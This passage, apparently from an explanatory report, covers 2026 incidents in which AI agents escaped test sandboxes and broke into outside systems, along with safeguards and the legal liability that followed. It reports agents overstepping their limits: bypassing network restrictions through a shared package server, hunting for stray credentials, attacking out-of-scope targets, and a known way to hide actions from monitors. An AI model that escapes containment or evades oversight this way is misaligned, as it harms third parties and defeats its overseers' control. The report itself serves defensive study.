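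The 2026 incidents provide better evidence on security. Anthropic believes that its models' break-ins would not have happened if its partner's test machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI's machines did have network restrictions, but the agents got around them through the shared package server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could reach this server, which had internet access, so they made it send requests for them.

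### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends giving agents credentials that permit only the actions a job needs and that expire quickly. Expiry helps when someone steals a key and uses it later, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the live data within seconds. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion.

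Limiting what an agent's credential can do isn't enough if the agent can also reach more powerful ones. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Operators should therefore keep other credentials off the machine. A separate program outside the sandbox can hold even the credential the agent needs and add it only to permitted requests.

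Mistakes in limiting agents' access are common, and Dhuri made one in a study of security limits. The test software left keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, but no agent used another company's key.

Narrow credentials take time to create, and jobs fail when a key expires too early. Some hosting services don't offer fine enough permissions. No published experiment measures how many accidents narrow credentials prevent, but they limit the damage regardless of the agent's judgement.

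### Separate test systems, delayed deletion and backups

A test copy protects the live system only if the agent has no credential for the live system and no network route to it. Naming one database "test" and the other "live" only gives the agent another written rule. Separation would also have blocked an agent in Anthropic's log that tried to restructure a live database. However, running a second system costs money, and some faults appear only with real customers' data.

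Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. This gives people time to notice a mistake, if the delay covers every way of deleting something. Railway's delay didn't cover requests sent by software, the kind agents usually make. Delayed deletion also requires extra storage and can create a legal problem if a customer has a right to have data erased promptly.

Backups let a company recover data that an agent deletes despite other limits. The agent's credential must not allow it to delete the backups, and somebody should practise restoring them. With a nightly backup, a company can still lose up to a day of new data. Neither blocking deletions nor keeping backups helps if an agent sends confidential data to a stranger.

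The evidence for these measures comes from incident reports, which show what happened when a safeguard was missing. These reports can't show how often the safeguards work, because companies rarely publish accounts of data they nearly lost.

### Enforced lists of permitted targets

A penetration-testing agent needs a network connection and attack tools, so the main question is which systems it can use them on. A firewall outside the agent's machine usually enforces the target list by dropping traffic to any address not on it. This would have stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company with the same name as its fictional target, because the firewall blocks unlisted addresses regardless of what the model has concluded about them.

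The list of permitted destinations can allow more than intended. One address may host several companies' websites, so permission to test one company's site could expose the others. A permitted server may also forward requests elsewhere, as OpenAI's package server did. A site where anyone can post, such as GitHub, gives the agent a way to send data out.

An enforced list also makes the test less thorough. Testers often discover a forgotten server that belongs to the client. With a fixed list, they have to stop and ask before examining it, a delay an attacker wouldn't face. The delay is probably worth accepting, since the agent can't reliably tell who owns a newly found machine.

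### Logs and automatic stops

A log of an agent's actions prevents nothing unless somebody reads it in time. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the test continued. Anthropic found a fourth break-in only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January 2026. In a letter about the first three incidents, US Rep. Casar's office observed that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

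An automatic stop acts on the log without waiting for a person to read it. Claude Code, for example, hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. Counts like these catch an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions but miss one whose actions all look normal, so the Cloud Security Alliance advises monitoring the whole sequence. For example, installing a package, looking up a password and contacting a website are each ordinary actions, but together they may be steps in a theft.

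What a monitor reads affects what it catches. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, its new live monitor caught the behaviour reliably, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI, by contrast, says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, which are easier to catch than new ones.

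A kill switch can also fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch didn't work when a research model got out of a restricted environment on 20 September. Operators should test the kill switch in advance, preferably during a run.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

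It also asked outside testers to adopt new practices. By default, a test machine may connect only to the model, and the access keys stay outside that machine. Before a test, staff check the isolation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. The prompt must state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). The false claim in the earlier prompts may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

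Anthropic initially saw the incidents mostly as failures of test set-up, but revised that view after a later assessment also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. On 9 October, after finding more unintended contact with real websites, it decided to cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI now runs high-risk model code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and is isolating or replacing shared services that could be used to bypass them. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

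OpenAI then had teams of agents attack the new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

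This is a better test than replaying an old incident, because the agents could look for new ways out. The test also shows that a sandbox can look secure until a capable agent attacks it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation has verified this.

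Anthropic's changes may soon get closer outside scrutiny. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

### Two example configurations

The table applies these limits to two invented jobs. In one, a coding agent fixes a fault in an online shop's checkout page. In the other, a penetration-testing agent examines two of the shop's servers.

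| Limit | Coding agent | Penetration-testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A temporary container holding a copy of the code | A virtual machine used only for this test |
| Network | A read-only store of approved packages, and the code repository | The two servers' addresses, enforced by a firewall the agent can't change |
| Credentials | A key that can push to one branch and expires after the job | Accounts created for the test and cancelled afterwards |
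| Live data | None; the agent works with invented customers | A separate backup that staff have practised restoring |
| Human approval | The plan at the start and the finished change | Any step that could alter data or interrupt service |
| Automatic stop | A spending cap, or three blocked actions in a row | Any attempt to contact another address |

Both agents also need a connection to the model, and this connection should run through a separate program that holds the API key. The agents' prompts should repeat the limits, so that the agents don't waste time attempting forbidden actions and a monitor can recognise attempts to break the limits.

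The coding agent can no longer delete the shop's database, even if it misunderstands the task or follows a planted instruction. It can still write an insecure checkout page, and the reviewer may miss the flaw. An approved package might also contain malware. If the build pipeline automatically runs code from the agent's branch with stronger credentials than the agent's own, the agent gains indirect access to whatever those credentials open. The shop should require a person to approve that step, as GitHub does by default for Copilot.

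More risk remains with the penetration-testing agent, because it has to attack real systems. It could crash a server it's allowed to attack by choosing a bad exploit, and the shop would lose sales even if the backup restored the data. If the agent breaks into a server, it may also be able to reach other machines from there. That traffic would come from the server, so it would bypass the firewall around the agent's virtual machine. The shop needs to restrict the servers' outgoing connections too, or have the agent test copies of the servers on a closed network.

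Any customer records the agent reads go to the model's provider unless the tester runs the model locally. Somebody also has to watch the test for hours, and that kind of attention fell sharply in Anthropic's experiment. The person watching should therefore be a backup to the automatic stop, with authority to end the test without asking anyone.

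## Who may run a security agent, and who answers for the harm it does?

People may run a security agent against their own systems, or against someone else's with the owner's permission. Without that permission, the same commands can be a crime. Legislators wrote computer misuse laws with human intruders in mind, so the laws are hard to apply when an agent goes outside its scope without being told to.

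### What permission covers

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond the access they have, and obtain information. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Neither offence depends on the tool used. Suppose an online shop hires a tester to examine two servers. The job includes guessing the administrator's password on those servers, but guessing it on a third server that belongs to the shop's supplier could be an offence, because the shop can't authorise access to a server it doesn't own.

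A written scope is therefore a tester's main legal protection. *The rise and rise of LLM-powered PenTesting systems*, by Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni, describes the standards that testers follow. Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires regular tests with a defined scope for systems that hold card data.

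A human tester who finds a machine not listed in the test's scope can stop and ask who owns it. In studies, agents have gone beyond the scope they were given, so Al-Sinani and colleagues recommend that people keep control of the scope and approve each command before it runs.

### Can an operator commit a crime by accident?

An attacker who sends an agent into a company's network is as guilty as one who types the commands. But nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into a stranger's system. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that US prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't pursue a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as it stands.

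Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the opposing case at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But an employee can know that an act is unauthorised, and courts can sometimes hold the employer responsible for what the employee knew and did. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, which looks a lot like knowledge. Law firms cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* say no court has decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion.

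A US appeals court ruled on a related question in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users, and won an order blocking the agent. The appeals court rejected the order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the court held that a person, not the tool, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. Perplexity's customers had asked its agent to shop, but nobody had asked for the attack on Hugging Face, so the ruling doesn't settle who, if anyone, accessed Hugging Face's machines in the legal sense.

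Accidental damage has led to a conviction before. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. He hadn't meant to do so much harm. His case differs from OpenAI's because he deliberately sent the program to other people's machines, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), written by lawyers, suggests a way around the problem of intent: the CFAA's provision on reckless damage. A company that turns off a model's safeguards but leaves it a network connection might be reckless. However, the provision still requires the access itself to be intentional. The CFAA also lets victims sue over violations, but not over negligently designed software.

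Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several incidents AI companies can no longer claim they didn't know what their agents might do. That seems right about the general risk that some agent may someday break in somewhere. But prosecutors have to prove something closer to knowledge that an agent is inside a particular company's network.

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

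### Negligence and contracts

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but not that it intended the harm. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose checking a test's isolation costs $5,000 and would prevent a break-in that would cost the victim $1 million. If the break-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the check would save $1,000 on average, and skipping it may be reasonable. If the chance was 1 in 100, the check would save $10,000 on average, and skipping it looks negligent.

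Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than a company taken by surprise, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission two months before the Hugging Face attack. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The comparison may be harsher than he intended, since a tiger's owner is traditionally liable for injuries even if the cage was securely locked.

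Contracts mostly determine who pays for the harm. A testing company can agree to cover its client's losses, but a third party whose server the agent attacked never signed that contract and can still sue. The Indian Express reports that victims could sue the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it, or both, and that the defendants could then sue each other. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, might have such a dispute over the machines left online by mistake.

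Few of these questions have reached a court. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI has been sued over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

Customers who run agents face the same risks. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, also by lawyers, advises companies to track which agents they use, set clear limits, keep records and practise their response to an incident. Records can count against a company if they show that it ignored a warning, but without them the company will struggle to show that it took care.

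### Cathedral and Anthropic

Even a test with permission can end in a dispute. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral reported through it that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days without success, but its agents then found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other suppliers' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

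The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, but no source code or models. The company says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

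The two companies disagree about the rules. In a Russian summary of The Washington Post's reporting, Antipov writes that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have a stake in the dispute. Cathedral sells security services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

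Anthropic's complaint, as reported, is about disclosure, not the break-in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were allowed to obtain. By that reasoning, an incomplete report might cost Cathedral its reward or breach a contract without making a permitted entry criminal.

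Authorisation is harder to establish when a test involves suppliers' software. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes the test as authorised, but press accounts don't establish whether the rules allowed testers to enter through other companies' products. Anthropic can permit access to its own accounts, but probably not attacks on a supplier's servers. A bounty programme that accepts agents should therefore state which suppliers are in scope, what data an agent may open after proving a flaw exists, and whether the tester must hand over complete logs. Those logs would probably also settle most of the argument over disclosure.

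### The US consumer protection inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is treating the incidents as a consumer protection matter. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing material and content about their privacy policies.

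The request for marketing material suggests a possible deception case. If a company advertised safeguards it didn't have, the FTC could call that deceptive without proving that anyone intended a break-in. US authorities have brought similar cases against companies that allegedly misrepresented their security before a breach. But this approach is indirect, because the harm to Hugging Face came from the break-in, not from an advertisement. A subpoena is also only a demand for information, not a finding that a company broke the law.

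### The Medicare portal

Australia's case began in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public products usually have.

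The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
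| 11 September | Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had waited to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to share even partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

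Notification was voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of 12 August, officials would have learned of the break-in after about 66 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining time passed before OpenAI had noticed anything, so a reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its review of old records costs more than $500,000 a day.

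On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and to make incident reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date, and the government expects to introduce its bill in 2027.

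Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Britain already has a similar offence for bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone bribes on its behalf, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With such an offence for agents, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the break-in, and the two sides would instead argue about which precautions were adequate.

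It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company might be safer not looking too hard for break-ins by its own agents.

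### Restricting the strongest models

Developers can also limit who can use a capable model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves a similar purpose for GPT-6 Astra, whose public version is more restricted.

The case for restriction is strongest where the newest models can do things that older ones can't, as on AISI's hardest simulated network. Keeping those abilities from attackers, even for a few months, gives the owners of well-defended systems time to repair flaws. A provider that knows who its users are can also watch for misuse and withdraw access.

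Open models and tools weaken the case for restriction. ARTEX runs on open models too, and an agent doesn't need the strongest model to exploit weak passwords and leaked keys. Restriction therefore does little to protect an organisation with poor basic security, and its benefit for everyone else shrinks as open models catch up.

Restriction also disadvantages defenders who don't get access. Australia's Department of Home Affairs, however, advises government agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That advice is reasonable for an agency with old software and weak passwords, but less convincing for the maintainers of a widely used program, who need to find obscure flaws before attackers do and may be too small a group to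 attract a provider's attention.

Vetting users doesn't keep their agents within scope. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models when the agents broke into other organisations. Before granting access, a provider could check the user's identity and also require enforced limits, such as a firewall that restricts the agent to the permitted targets.
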